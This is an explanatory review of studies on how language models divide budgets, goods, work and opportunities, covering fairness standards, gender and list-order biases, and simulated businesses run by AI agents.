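The best division did better in 71 of the 72 such comparisons across all fields, settings and budgets. The other was a tie, in which Claude Opus 4.8 with tools solved 4.46 mathematics problems under both divisions.

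No model could have matched the best division reliably, because finding it requires knowing in advance how each problem will go. The best division is also chosen as the highest of many estimates, each based on only five runs, so luck inflates its score. An equal split, which gives each problem a sixth of the budget, is a fairer comparison. In the setting without tools, at the 80% budget, the equal split beat the models' own division for three or four of the six models (the paper gives both figures). This comparison still somewhat favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any successful solo attempt fitted within that sixth. At the 20% budget, an equal split would have been hopeless for GPT-5.5, leaving it 6 tokens for each abstract puzzle.

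Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the problems, which provides better evidence of misallocation. Without tools, every model at both budgets was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first. At the 20% budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, compared with about 17% under an equal split. If an organisation gave a model a list of cases to investigate, the last cases might likewise get less attention for no good reason. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause. When two models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, they were on average only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than when they saw that problem alone.

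Wang and colleagues also examined why agents missed problems that would have received part of the budget under the best division. With the 20% budget, four of the six models most often missed problems because they had spent the budget on others. This accounted for 42% of GLM-5.2's misses and 95% of Hy-3's. With the 80% budget, four models most often missed problems because they stopped after partial progress. GPT-5.5 did this in 55% of its misses, on problems it had solved when working alone. At both budgets, Qwen3.7 Max mostly missed problems because it started them too late. Agents rarely adapted well. Four of the models changed their strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5–63.4% of runs, and GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did.

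Wang and colleagues improved programming scores by requiring three of the models to look at every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's programming score at the 20% budget rose from 2.60 to 4.10, and GLM-5.2 and Hy-3 improved too. On abstract puzzles, however, Hy-3's score fell from 1.22 to 0.48. They suggest that a quick look is informative in programming, where tests show whether code works, but often wastes budget elsewhere.

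### Coloured balls and reusable scripts

*R³-Bench* can't easily distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge to divide a budget from one that has it but fails to use it. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) addresses this by presenting the same decision in four ways. A model sees 60 items of eight types, one at a time, and may commit to only three types. Committing to a type earns a point for the current item and for every later item of that type. Three types make up about 28% of items each, and the other five make up 3% each, but the model isn't told this.

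The best approach in these sequences is to let a type go by once and commit when it comes up again. Waiting costs one point at most, while committing to a rare type wastes a third of the budget. The four conditions differ in what the model sees and has to do:

- R0: the items are coloured balls, and the model keeps or passes each one.
- R1: the items are mathematical problems, and the model claims or skips each type without solving anything.
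- R2: to claim a type, the model must also write code that solves it, though the score doesn't depend on whether the code works.
- R3: the model writes a working script, which is tested and reused on later problems of that type.

The table gives the share of commitments that each model made the first time it saw a type, over 24 sequences. Lower is better.

| Model | R0 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
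| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited in the ball version but almost never in the script version. Opus wrote that it was "still gathering information" in the ball version, but in the script version it began a sequence by announcing a script for the first problem it saw. Wang and Xu also deducted a stated number of points for each commitment. The size of the deduction affected choices about balls but not choices that required code, much as cost hardly affected the newsvendors' orders.

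The early commitments are less clearly errors than they appear in the table. Wang and Xu built the sequences so that a rare type always appears among the first three items, which puts early commitment at a disadvantage. In these sequences, waiting for a second appearance earns 43.0 points on average and committing at once earns 34.6. But for someone who knows only that there are eight types, and considers every mixture of them equally likely, the expected scores are 37.0 and 36.7. Given the information it has, a model that commits at once therefore gives up almost nothing. It still has no justification for treating the same information differently depending on whether the items are balls or scripts.

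The cause isn't certain either. The instructions that required code also told the model that its code should work, so writing code may not be what makes the difference. Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, and they might do better with it on. Wang and Xu conjecture that training on unrelated coding problems, each rewarded separately, teaches models to focus on the current problem, since nothing they build for it is useful in later ones.

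### Knowing the rule and applying it

Each of the four models in *AllocBench* followed a sensible rule in one setting and dropped it in another, which suggests that they had the rule but failed to apply it consistently. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, seems to have lacked the rule, since it committed at first sight 74% of the time even with coloured balls. Wang and Xu trained it on the ball version until that share fell to 6%. The improvement carried over to coins in a treasure chest and arrows in a quiver, but not to mathematical problems.

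Liu and colleagues found failures of both kinds in the newsvendor problem. In some replies, the model calculated the best order correctly but then chose a different one. In one, GPT-4 calculated 225 from the formula but ordered 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. When the researchers supplied the formula and changed demand to between 901 and 1,200 copies, the best orders were 1,125 at the lower cost and 975 at the higher cost. GPT-4o ordered 1,126 and 976 on average, and GPT-4 ordered 1,112 and 980. The Llama model ordered about 1,001 at both costs, so the formula helped it little.

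Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases persist even when models have the formula. That is true of Llama, but GPT-4's remaining errors in this test would make very little difference to the outcome. The GPT models seem to have erred mostly because they didn't use the formula unless reminded.

Other kinds of task show a similar gap between what a model works out and what it does. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 27B had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, using a rule that adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. It correctly worked out which option the rule favoured 89% of the time, but did not always choose it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied agents moving around simple grid worlds. The researchers estimated what the agents had worked out about their surroundings from the agents' reports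 and the network's internal activity, and found this information more reliable than the agents' behaviour. Their measurements don't show why any particular decision went wrong.

If a model can state the rule but not apply it, an obvious remedy is to let software apply it, and recent evidence for this is strong. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested four models on problems in stock control, queueing and choosing which products to sell, giving them a Python tool and an exact mathematical description of each problem. Many of the stock problems extended the newsvendor problem by adding delivery delays and stock that carries over. GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best published method on almost every problem. It could do so even when it had to write one program for a whole class of problems without seeing the numbers for each one.

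Access to a Python tool was not enough to ensure a near-optimal policy. GPT-5.1, released eight months before Sol, had the same tool, but on six small stock problems with known exact solutions, its general program led to costs 30–79% higher than the best policy's. Sol's program led to costs at most 0.14% higher.

Baek then took the tool away from Sol. When asked for an ordering policy for one stock problem at a time, Sol used simple formulas in five of six cases, and these cost 3.5–13% more than the best standard method. When Sol instead wrote a general program, without being able to run it, the program beat the standard methods on all six problems. The program could search for good settings when someone ran it later, so Sol did not have to do that calculation in its own text. For a recurring decision, asking a capable model for a program may therefore work better than asking it for each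 answer.

But a solver can't correct a poor description of the problem. When Baek asked Sol for one program to control every kind of queueing network, it produced a reasonable general rule that cost up to 98% more than the best policy on the simplest networks. Separate requests for each kind had brought the cost on those networks to within 0.01% of the best. Baek also supplied the goal, the constraints and all the costs in every test, whereas a manager deciding how much to order would have to work these out first.

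## Dividing goods, tasks and opportunities among people

The newsvendor and budget problems had a clear goal, either profit or the number of problems solved. When a model divides things among people, the goal is in dispute, because reasonable standards of fairness can lead to different divisions of the same goods.

### Standards that disagree

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with two people, here called Ana and Ben, and three goods, here a bicycle, a desk and a lamp. Points show how much each person values each good.

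| | Bicycle | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Economists have several standards for judging a division:

- Equal shares, or proportionality: each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value, as they see it.
- Envy-freeness: nobody would rather have someone else's share.
- Equitability: everyone values their own share equally.
- Maximin, associated with the philosopher John Rawls: the worst-off person does as well as possible.
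- Total welfare: the sum of everyone's values is as high as possible.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a set of amounts is. For n people with amounts x,

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average x)

If Ana's share is worth 80 and Ben's 40, the Gini coefficient is (40 + 40) / (2 × 4 × 60), or about 0.17. The coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything.

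Proportionality would require at least 50 points each, and no division of these goods achieves that. The other four standards each recommend something different.

| Standard | Ana gets | Ben gets | Points (Ana, Ben) | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | Bicycle | Desk | 45, 40 | 85 | 0.03 |
| Equitability | Lamp | Bicycle | 35, 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Maximin | Bicycle | Desk, lamp | 45, 65 | 110 | 0.09 |
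| Total welfare | Bicycle, lamp | Desk | 80, 40 | 120 | 0.17 |

Every division that uses all three goods makes someone envious, so the envy-free division leaves the lamp with nobody. The equitable division wastes the desk, and both Ana and Ben would be better off with the envy-free one. Total welfare has a different weakness because it depends on comparing one person's points with another's. If Ben doubled all his numbers, the highest total would come from giving him everything. Doubling them wouldn't affect envy-freeness, because each person compares the shares using only their own values.

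### Finding an equal division

Hosseini and Khanna took ten division problems from a 2007 study in which people proposed the divisions they considered fairest. They gave each problem 100 times to four models from 2024. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each standard, and one answer can meet several.

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
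| Equitable | 30.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Envy-free | 43.8 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 38.6 | 25.8 |
| Highest total | 12.4 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 36.2 |

The main difference is that people proposed equitable divisions about four times as often as the models did. In one problem, 32.6% of people chose the only division that made everyone's share equally valuable. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

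Money makes equality easier to achieve, because it can go to whoever has the least valuable goods. One problem has three people, three goods and 5 units of money. Giving each person one suitable good leaves them with 45, 40 and 45 points, so giving all the money to the second person makes everyone equal. Of the human respondents, 55.1% chose this allocation, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's. Another 12.7% of respondents gave the money to the third person, who would otherwise have envied the first. In another problem, everyone valued the goods identically, and every model except GPT-4o usually split the money equally, which did not reduce the inequality.

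The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna had the models choose from a menu of four or five divisions, most of them popular with people. GPT-4o then picked the equitable division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama picked it in under 2% of their answers. On a menu where every division was unequal, GPT-4o chose the division with the smallest gap 89 times in 100, while Gemini chose the one with the largest gap 93 times.

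GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to have favoured equality but failed to find equal divisions. Hosseini and Khanna's test on Ana and Ben's problem supports this. When explicitly asked for the equitable division, GPT-4o found it 16% of the time, Claude 12%, and Gemini and Llama 1%. When asked for the highest total, the four models succeeded 88–100% of the time. The highest total is easy to find by giving each good to whoever values it most. Finding an equal division requires comparing whole divisions, and even this small problem has 27, since each of the three goods can go to Ana, Ben or nobody.

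### Told to be fair

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and 15 goods. The prompt told the models to divide the goods "fairly" without defining the word. The models had to reply with only a machine-readable list of who got each good, and could not reason first.

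Cookson and colleagues measured fairness with a weaker form of envy-freeness, in which each person may ignore one good in anyone else's share. A score of 35% means that somebody valued their own share at only 35% of another person's, even after ignoring the best good in the other person's share. The models averaged 17–36% on this measure and reached 92–94% of the highest possible total welfare. A standard algorithm maximises the product of the values people place on their own shares, which protects people with little because one value near zero brings the whole product near zero. It scored 100% on fairness and reached 86% of the highest possible total welfare, 6–8 percentage points less than the models.

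In these problems, some people could have more than twice as many points as others, and maximising total welfare favours the people with more points. As the differences grew, the models' divisions became much less fair, while total welfare stayed high. The models did better on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where everyone has the same number of points.

Defining the weaker form of envy-freeness in the prompt made the divisions somewhat fairer, but they still became less fair as the differences in points grew. Cookson and colleagues then stated the same requirement as a purely mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or goods. GPT-4o and Gemini now followed it about equally well however unequal the points were, though Claude still tended to favour a higher point total. GPT-4o and Gemini could therefore follow the rule more closely than they had earlier,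 and something about the original setting had made them depart from it. The results were similar whether the goods were heirlooms for siblings or machines for teams.

The answer format may explain part of the models' apparent preference for total welfare. Hosseini and Khanna found that when models had to answer immediately in a format similar to the one Cookson and colleagues used, several more often gave each good to the person who valued it most. They suggest that the format turns the task into finding the best recipient for each good. Cookson and colleagues used such a format throughout, so their result describes models that could not search for a better allocation before answering.

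### Handing out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to hand out paid work one task at a time. Each model played the mayor of a small town with 12 residents, who earned a commission for every task they received, whether or not they completed it. The residents were smaller language models answering mathematical and research questions. Each of the 63 runs had 50 tasks, designed so that the same residents tended to do well throughout. Giving the work to the best residents therefore produced more but left the others with less income.

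The instructions asked for a "fair" and "efficient" allocation in similar words, and the model saw the current Gini coefficient after every task. Shi and colleagues scored the results as

score = (1 − Gini of the task counts) × (correct answers / cost)

and compared the models with some simple rules. The table includes the best and worst of the 20 models.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return on cost | Score |
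|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Both rules beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them. The ranking depends on multiplying equality by return, which is only one way to combine them. Someone who cared only about output would prefer the second rule by a wide margin.

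Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour productivity over equality. Every model did distribute the work less equally than random choice did, but none achieved 60% of the return of the second rule. GPT-5 High distributed the work least equally of all the models and had the second-lowest return, which looks more like poor allocation than a preference for productivity.

One cause may be that the model trusted test scores too much. At the start, it saw each resident's scores on standard tests, which don't show how much the resident costs. The correlation between those scores and the number of tasks a resident received was 0.80 for GPT-5 High and 0.56 for DeepSeek V3. GPT-5 High seems to have kept giving work to residents with high scores even when others offered better value.

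Shi and colleagues also found that allocations were less equal when reasoning was shorter. When they limited DeepSeek V3 to one sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to about 0.45, while its return barely rose. Promising rewards for equal division, or threatening penalties for inequality, raised the equality score by an average of 0.08 across ten models but usually lowered the return.

### Judging one's own share

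In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) made the model one of the people receiving a share. In the standard version, four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the model says whether its own share is acceptable. In one example, the model values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket that it values at $73 together. This is 31% of the total, which is more than an equal share. The researchers had already asked 150 people these questions, and they matched each person with a simulated participant that saw the same ten questions in the same order.

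Most of the models were stricter than people. When participants saw only their own share, people accepted 80% of the shares that met proportionality or one of two weaker standards, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. When participants could see everyone's shares, people accepted 86% and these two models accepted only 19%. DeepSeek-70B's acceptance rates were close to those of people. The models nearly always accepted envy-free divisions, which people accepted less often.

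In another version, participants could swap shares with another pirate and knew how much the others valued the shares. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. Some people also made swaps that left themselves worse off but helped the other pirate, which most of the models never did.

This seems to contradict the findings about total welfare and productivity, since one would not expect models that tolerate so much inequality to be stricter than people about fairness. The age of the models can't fully explain the conflict, because Gemini 2.5 Pro distributed work very unequally when playing a mayor but rejected most of the less generous shares when playing a pirate.

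The model's role is one likely explanation. A pirate who gets a poor share is personally worse off, while a mayor who gives most of the work to a few residents is not. Rejecting a share also had no consequences in the pirate experiment, because the question ended there. In a real negotiation, refusing an offer might mean getting nothing.

Judging a division is also much easier than making one. A pirate who can see all four shares only has to add up the value of each and compare. There are 5¹⁵ (about 30 billion) ways to divide 15 goods among five people, and Cookson and colleagues' models had to choose one without reasoning. Their divisions don't show whether the models would have approved of them if someone else had proposed them. Hosseini and Khanna's menus suggest that GPT-4o and Claude would often have disapproved.

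The researchers also measured different things. Cookson and colleagues compared models with an algorithm, and Han and colleagues compared them with people, so a model can be both less fair than the algorithm and stricter than the people. Shi and colleagues explicitly asked for efficiency as well as fairness, and they counted tasks instead of asking whether anyone minded having fewer.

Han and colleagues provide direct evidence that the wording of a question affects the standard a model applies. They used another model to classify the standards that three models applied in their written reasoning. When the models saw only their own share, 75–100% of their reasoning relied on proportionality. When they could swap a share that wasn't envy-free, 65–97% of their reasoning considered only their own gain. An organisation that uses a model in an allocation process may therefore be choosing a standard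 of fairness without realising it, through how it words the question.

### Names and places in the list

Deciding who gets a job or a loan also divides something scarce, and many features of a person should make no difference to the decision. Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations for *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, published by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. Being chosen was welcome in half of the situations, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and unwelcome in the rest, such as a dismissal or an eviction. Each person had a document describing the relevant facts, with a name and gender at the top. Every pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

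For welcome outcomes, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of nearly 24,000 decisions, an effect Rozado calls small. A model that ignored gender would choose the same document both times, so women would be chosen half the time. To reach 56.4%, the models must have chosen the woman both times in at least 12.8% of pairs, or about one in eight. Removing the gender field lowered women's share only to 54.1%, probably because the names still revealed gender.

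For unwelcome outcomes, the models chose men about as often as women (51.3% of the time). Differences between ethnic groups were very small for welcome outcomes and disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field, even though the names remained. Ethnic groups did not differ significantly for unwelcome outcomes.

The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender. For welcome outcomes, models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time. By the same arithmetic, reversing the list would change at least 14.4% of the choices, provided the stronger documents were equally likely to come first or second. Rozado swapped the labels and seems to have left the documents in place, so that balance would depend on chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large across so many pairs, and other studies have found that models favour options because of their position in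 a list. The order effect mostly disappeared for unwelcome outcomes.

These figures come from forced choices, as do the exchange rates between lives. The models had to name one person, so they couldn't declare a tie between two equally good candidates. Ten of the 20 models had written the documents, and real applications vary in ways that such documents may not. Small preferences are likely to matter most when candidates are hard to separate, so the effects should be weaker if real candidates differ more clearly.

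Judging candidates one at a time may avoid some of the problem. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured women's names when comparing two CVs, but gave men and women similar ratings when rating each CV separately. But separate ratings may not distinguish candidates well. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, models gave very different sums of money almost the same rating when rating each sum separately.

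Telling a model that it is one of the people receiving goods can also change how it divides them. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's problems, GPT-4o's most common division then gave its own character 52 points instead of 43. Llama, in the same role, more often chose the division that gave its character only 20. In the original human study, having a stake did not significantly change people's answers.

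### Different values and plain mistakes

Preferring total welfare and preferring equality are both respectable moral positions, though they often conflict. A model that consistently maximises the total when asked for a "fair" division interprets a vague word in a way that many people would reject, but this isn't an error. It is an error if the prompt defines fairness as freedom from envy and the model violates that definition to reach a higher total.

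Some results can't reflect values. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's problems, a single division was envy-free, did the most for the worst-off person and had the highest total benefit. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it in 99 of 100 attempts when it had to answer in a fixed format, but only 7 times after the researchers listed the goods in a different order. The division still met all three standards, so the change must be an error.

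Changes in wording need more careful interpretation because they sometimes change the question. Han and colleagues found that models approved of fewer shares when asked whether a share was "fair" instead of "acceptable". That is reasonable, since people often accept unfair shares. Requiring a particular answer format changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common division in seven of Hosseini and Khanna's ten problems, and GPT-4o's in three, even though the format has no bearing on what anyone deserves.

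Whether strictness is an error depends on whom the model is acting for. A model that judges shares as an independent critic isn't making an error by being strict, though people may disagree with its standard. But if it negotiates for someone who would gladly take the offer, refusing is a mistake, because that person's wishes are the standard. Copying the most common human answer wouldn't fully solve this, because people often disagree about intermediate shares. Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers, and one mostly learned to give the majority's answer, whether or not the division was fair.

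The gender and order effects in Rozado's experiments are nearly the same size, but only the gender effect has a possible defence. Some people believe that fairness can require favouring a disadvantaged group, and an organisation could openly adopt such a policy where the law allows it. There is no similar argument for giving a patient a transplant because they were listed first. An organisation can check for an order effect by asking the model again with the candidates reversed. If the answer changes, it is not a reliable reason to prefer either person, and tossing a coin would be fairer than following the order of the list.

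## Simulated businesses run over months or years

Most of the tests so far end soon after each decision, but a business decision can still limit several others a month later. For example, once the manager of a rental shop promises its only tent to a family for Saturday, the shop can't also rent it out from Thursday to Saturday, however good the offer, because the tent has to be returned and cleaned before the family can use it.

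Small errors also have time to add up. A manager who gets 99 decisions in 100 right has only a 13% chance of making 200 decisions without a mistake (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). How much this matters depends on what a mistake costs and whether the business can recover. A single question can't test that, so researchers have models run simulated companies for months or years of simulated time. A conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026) lists about 2,000 turns for one run of a vending-machine simulation and 175 or fewer for the other tests.

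### A season of equipment rental

*OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) had seven models, most of them only a few months old at the time, run an outdoor-equipment shop in Beijing for 200 simulated days. The shop starts with 3,000 yuan in cash and 27 items, and receives about 1,100 booking requests over the season. Walk-in customers compete for the same equipment. The model sets prices, accepts or declines bookings, and buys and sells stock. The benchmark caps the total purchase cost of the equipment, so the model soon has to sell one item to buy another.

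Returned equipment needs cleaning and can't go out again the same day. If the shop cancels a booking, it pays the customer 25% of the first day's rent with a week's notice, rising to 100% for a same-day cancellation. The final value of the business is its cash plus the resale value of its equipment, minus what it owes.

Huang and colleagues compared the models with a fixed rule called Calendar, which stocks the same twelve products at fixed prices all season and allows one day for cleaning. It accepts a booking if the rent exceeds the cleaning cost and the equipment is expected to be available. The table gives the increase in the business's value, in yuan, in two simulated worlds with different customers.

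| Manager | World 1 | World 2 | Average | Bookings served (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,460 | 2,653 | 2,557 | 253.5 |
| Calendar (rule) | 1,104 | 1,135 | 1,120 | 156.5 |
| GPT 6 Luna | 1,237 | 658 | 947 | 206.5 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1,198 | 274 | 736 | 263 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 610 | 662 | 636 | 296.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 403 | −94 | 155 | 238.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 120 | −582 | −231 | 243.5 |
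| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −645 | −502 | −573 | 294.5 |

Only Sol beat the rule in both worlds. Calendar served the fewest bookings and took in less rent than Opus, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek, but its costs were so much lower that it ended up ahead of all four.

Each model ran the shop only once in each world, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change with more runs. Luna's results in the two worlds differ by 580 yuan. Sol's lead is more reliable, since it beat the rule by more than 1,300 yuan in both worlds. The rule may have had an advantage, because the people who chose its products and prices also built the simulated customers.

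### Cleaning time and double bookings

Every day, the models received instructions that returned equipment can't be rented out again on the day it comes back, but several still planned as if it could. Huang and colleagues checked whether the shop had enough stock for each new booking. Allowing a day for cleaning lowered the share of bookings with enough stock by 5–22 percentage points for DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiMo, and by under 4 points for Sol, Opus and Luna.

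DeepSeek had recorded the cleaning rule and applied it correctly by day 39. On day 178 it was preparing for a booking that needed three chairs, and it correctly counted only one that would be ready, because the others were due back on the day of the pickup. But it had already confirmed the booking by mistake, and it took that confirmation as evidence that the rules allowed same-day reuse. It wrote this conclusion in its notes for the next day. The chairs came back on time but went into cleaning and missed the pickup, which cost the shop 16 yuan in compensation.

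Even the best model sometimes promised the same thing twice. Sol's shop had one long-running lantern, which Sol had promised to a customer for days 90–92. On day 82, Sol looked up that booking and then accepted another that needed the lantern for days 89–92. It noticed the clash six days later. The first customer refused to change the terms, and Sol had to cancel and pay 40.50 yuan. Opus made a similar slip while preparing for a chair shortage several days away. It had just read in the cleaning schedule that the sleeping bags for the next morning's booking wouldn't be ready, but it did nothing about them.

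Each of these lapses costs little, but they add up. GLM paid an average of 1,578 yuan in compensation over a season, more than Calendar's entire gain, while Sol paid 241. The errors also tend to be promises of more than the shop can deliver, so they wouldn't average out over a longer season.

Ordinary booking software would have prevented some of these errors. The simulation lets the shop confirm a booking without checking whether the equipment will be free. Huang and colleagues also gave the models a fixed set of business tools and no way to write and run programs, although Baek found that Sol managed stock best when it wrote a program. The results therefore describe models that track a calendar through text and notes, which few businesses would have them do.

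### Low prices and idle equipment

Opus kept its promises fairly well but earned about a quarter as much as Sol, partly because it charged less. Huang and colleagues found 77 bookings that both models had completed for the same customer request, with the same equipment and dates. Opus charged less in 75 of them. Its total rent on these bookings was 30% lower in one world and 37% lower in the other. For two four-day bookings of a table, two chairs and cookware, Opus charged 33 yuan per booking and Sol charged 60.

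This is good evidence of a systematic error, because the same simulated customers accepted Sol's higher prices. Opus repeatedly recommended concessions in its notes after customers rejected a quote. But the comparison leaves out customers whom Sol lost by asking too much, so it doesn't show that Sol's prices were the best. The matched bookings also account for less than a fifth of the difference between the two shops' gains (360 of 1,850 yuan in one world and 283 of 1,991 in the other). Opus later turned down other offers because it had already committed its cookware to low-priced bookings.

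Running a shop also requires repeatedly checking whether its money is in the right equipment. On day 42, Sol could buy either a sixth comfort chair or a seventeenth lightweight chair. The sixteen lightweight chairs had earned 279 yuan in the previous month and the five comfort chairs 119, but a sixth comfort chair would let the shop serve groups of six. Sol bought the comfort chair, correctly basing the decision on what one more chair would add.

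Luna came up with a similar idea but dropped it. It owned a comfort chair that had cost about 103 yuan, and on day 49 it found a possible way to pay for a cheaper model at about 36 yuan. On day 65, with almost no room left under the equipment ceiling, it kept the expensive chair, partly because of the rent that chair had already earned. Past rent helps predict future rent, but Luna didn't account for the opportunity cost or return to its earlier plan. It bought the cheaper chairs on day 116. In the meantime, walk-in customers at each shop had asked for 141 comfort chairs. Sol supplied 46 and Luna 16, though their prices and other stock also differed.

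Luna was also too cautious in protecting some bookings. It once withheld a sleeping pad from walk-in customers for twelve days before a booked pickup. Huang and colleagues calculated that renting it out once in that time would have earned nearly 10 yuan after costs, with the pad due back a week before the pickup. Across 40 sampled days in each world, slightly loosening one such limit would have helped Luna on 31% of days and Sol on 12.5%.

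Models could weigh these costs when they faced a conflict directly. DeepSeek, the worst performer, once found that two bookings needed the same sleeping bag and pad. It compared the rents and the compensation, then paid 7.86 yuan to cancel a booking worth 13.20 and keep one worth 73.50. The models seem to have had the right method but used it only some of the time, as with the scripts and coloured balls in *AllocBench*.

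### A lender that runs out of cash

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulation called EnterpriseArena, in which eleven models available in March 2026 each managed the finances of a consumer lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million, and if its cash ever falls below zero, the run stops with a score of zero. Otherwise, the score is five times the final year's revenue plus the remaining cash, minus $5,000 for each information request.

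Each month the manager can take one of three actions: ask investors or lenders for money, close the books to get accurate accounts, or do nothing. A request for money may fail. If it succeeds, the company gets 70–100% of the amount one to six months later. Borrowing is easier than selling shares but adds interest payments. The economy follows real historical data, with the dates disguised, and turns from good to bad around months 40–60, when most failed runs ended.

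The table gives results for five of the models and for two finance professionals who did the same task.

| Manager | Runs survived | Months raising money | Months closing the books | Months doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | 3.4% | 94.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 13.5% | 28.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 4.1% | 26.4% | 69.5% |
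| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 5.2% | 0% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 99.1% |

Han and colleagues report that only 16% of runs survived. That figure matches 8 survivals in 50 runs by ten of the models, with five runs each. It seems to omit Gemini, whose 50% survival rate can't come from five runs. The average survival rate across all eleven models is 19%. Five models had no surviving runs.

GPT-5.4 examined the company's position at the start and then almost never acted. The company's cash still grew from $15 million to a peak of about $39 million, then ran out after 43 months on average. Qwen3.5-397B repeatedly requested forecasts based on its own assumptions but never closed the books to check them. It also put off raising money until the cash was almost gone, when a delay of up to six months could be fatal.

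Doing nothing is hard to defend in this simulation, because in a month without fundraising, closing the books uses nothing the manager could save for later. But accurate accounts weren't enough to keep a company in business. Haiku closed its books almost as often as the small Qwen model and usually failed. Money raised before the downturn probably mattered more. The professionals raised an average of $207 million and the small Qwen model $92 million, while GPT-5.4 raised less than $2 million.

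Larger models did not generally do better. The Qwen model with 9 billion parameters survived four of five runs, and the one with 397 billion survived one. A gap this wide would occur about a fifth of the time if the two were equally good, so the result doesn't show that the smaller model is better.

The human comparison is also weaker than it looks. The two professionals have 8 and 14 years of experience, as do the two experts who checked the simulator for realism. If they are the same people, they may have known what would happen in the simulation. Comparing the professionals with a simple rule, such as "raise money early while investors are willing", would have shown how much of their success depended on judgement.

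### Twenty vending machines

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) did include a fairly sophisticated rule. Five models each managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The machines stand in places such as factories, campuses and hotels, and share one warehouse. Orders take about three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The rule estimates demand from the last 30 days, sets stock levels with the newsvendor's critical fractile, restocks weekly and tries out small price changes.

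| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 0.60% |
| Rule | 211 | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 0.60% |

Every run made money. Sol beat the rule in all three of its runs, and no other model beat it in the remaining 12. All the runs took place in the same simulated world, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do with different customers.

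Sonnet wasted almost no stock and earned the most profit per yuan invested in it, so a manager who judged by either measure would have rated it the best of the five models. Yet its machines stood completely empty on 25% of machine-days, although it had products for them in the warehouse. Full shelves may matter more in this simulation than in reality, because its designers assumed that a fuller machine makes every product more attractive. At half capacity, each product loses about 29% of its appeal. But leaving machines empty was still a mistake, because the models had information that fuller machines sell faster.

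Sol had weaknesses too. Its pricing cost each machine an estimated 30 yuan a day in lost earnings, compared with 1–4 yuan for the other models, though part of this gap may arise because Sol's machines had more to sell. Moving Sol's product ranges to better-suited sites would also have helped more than doing the same with the rule's.

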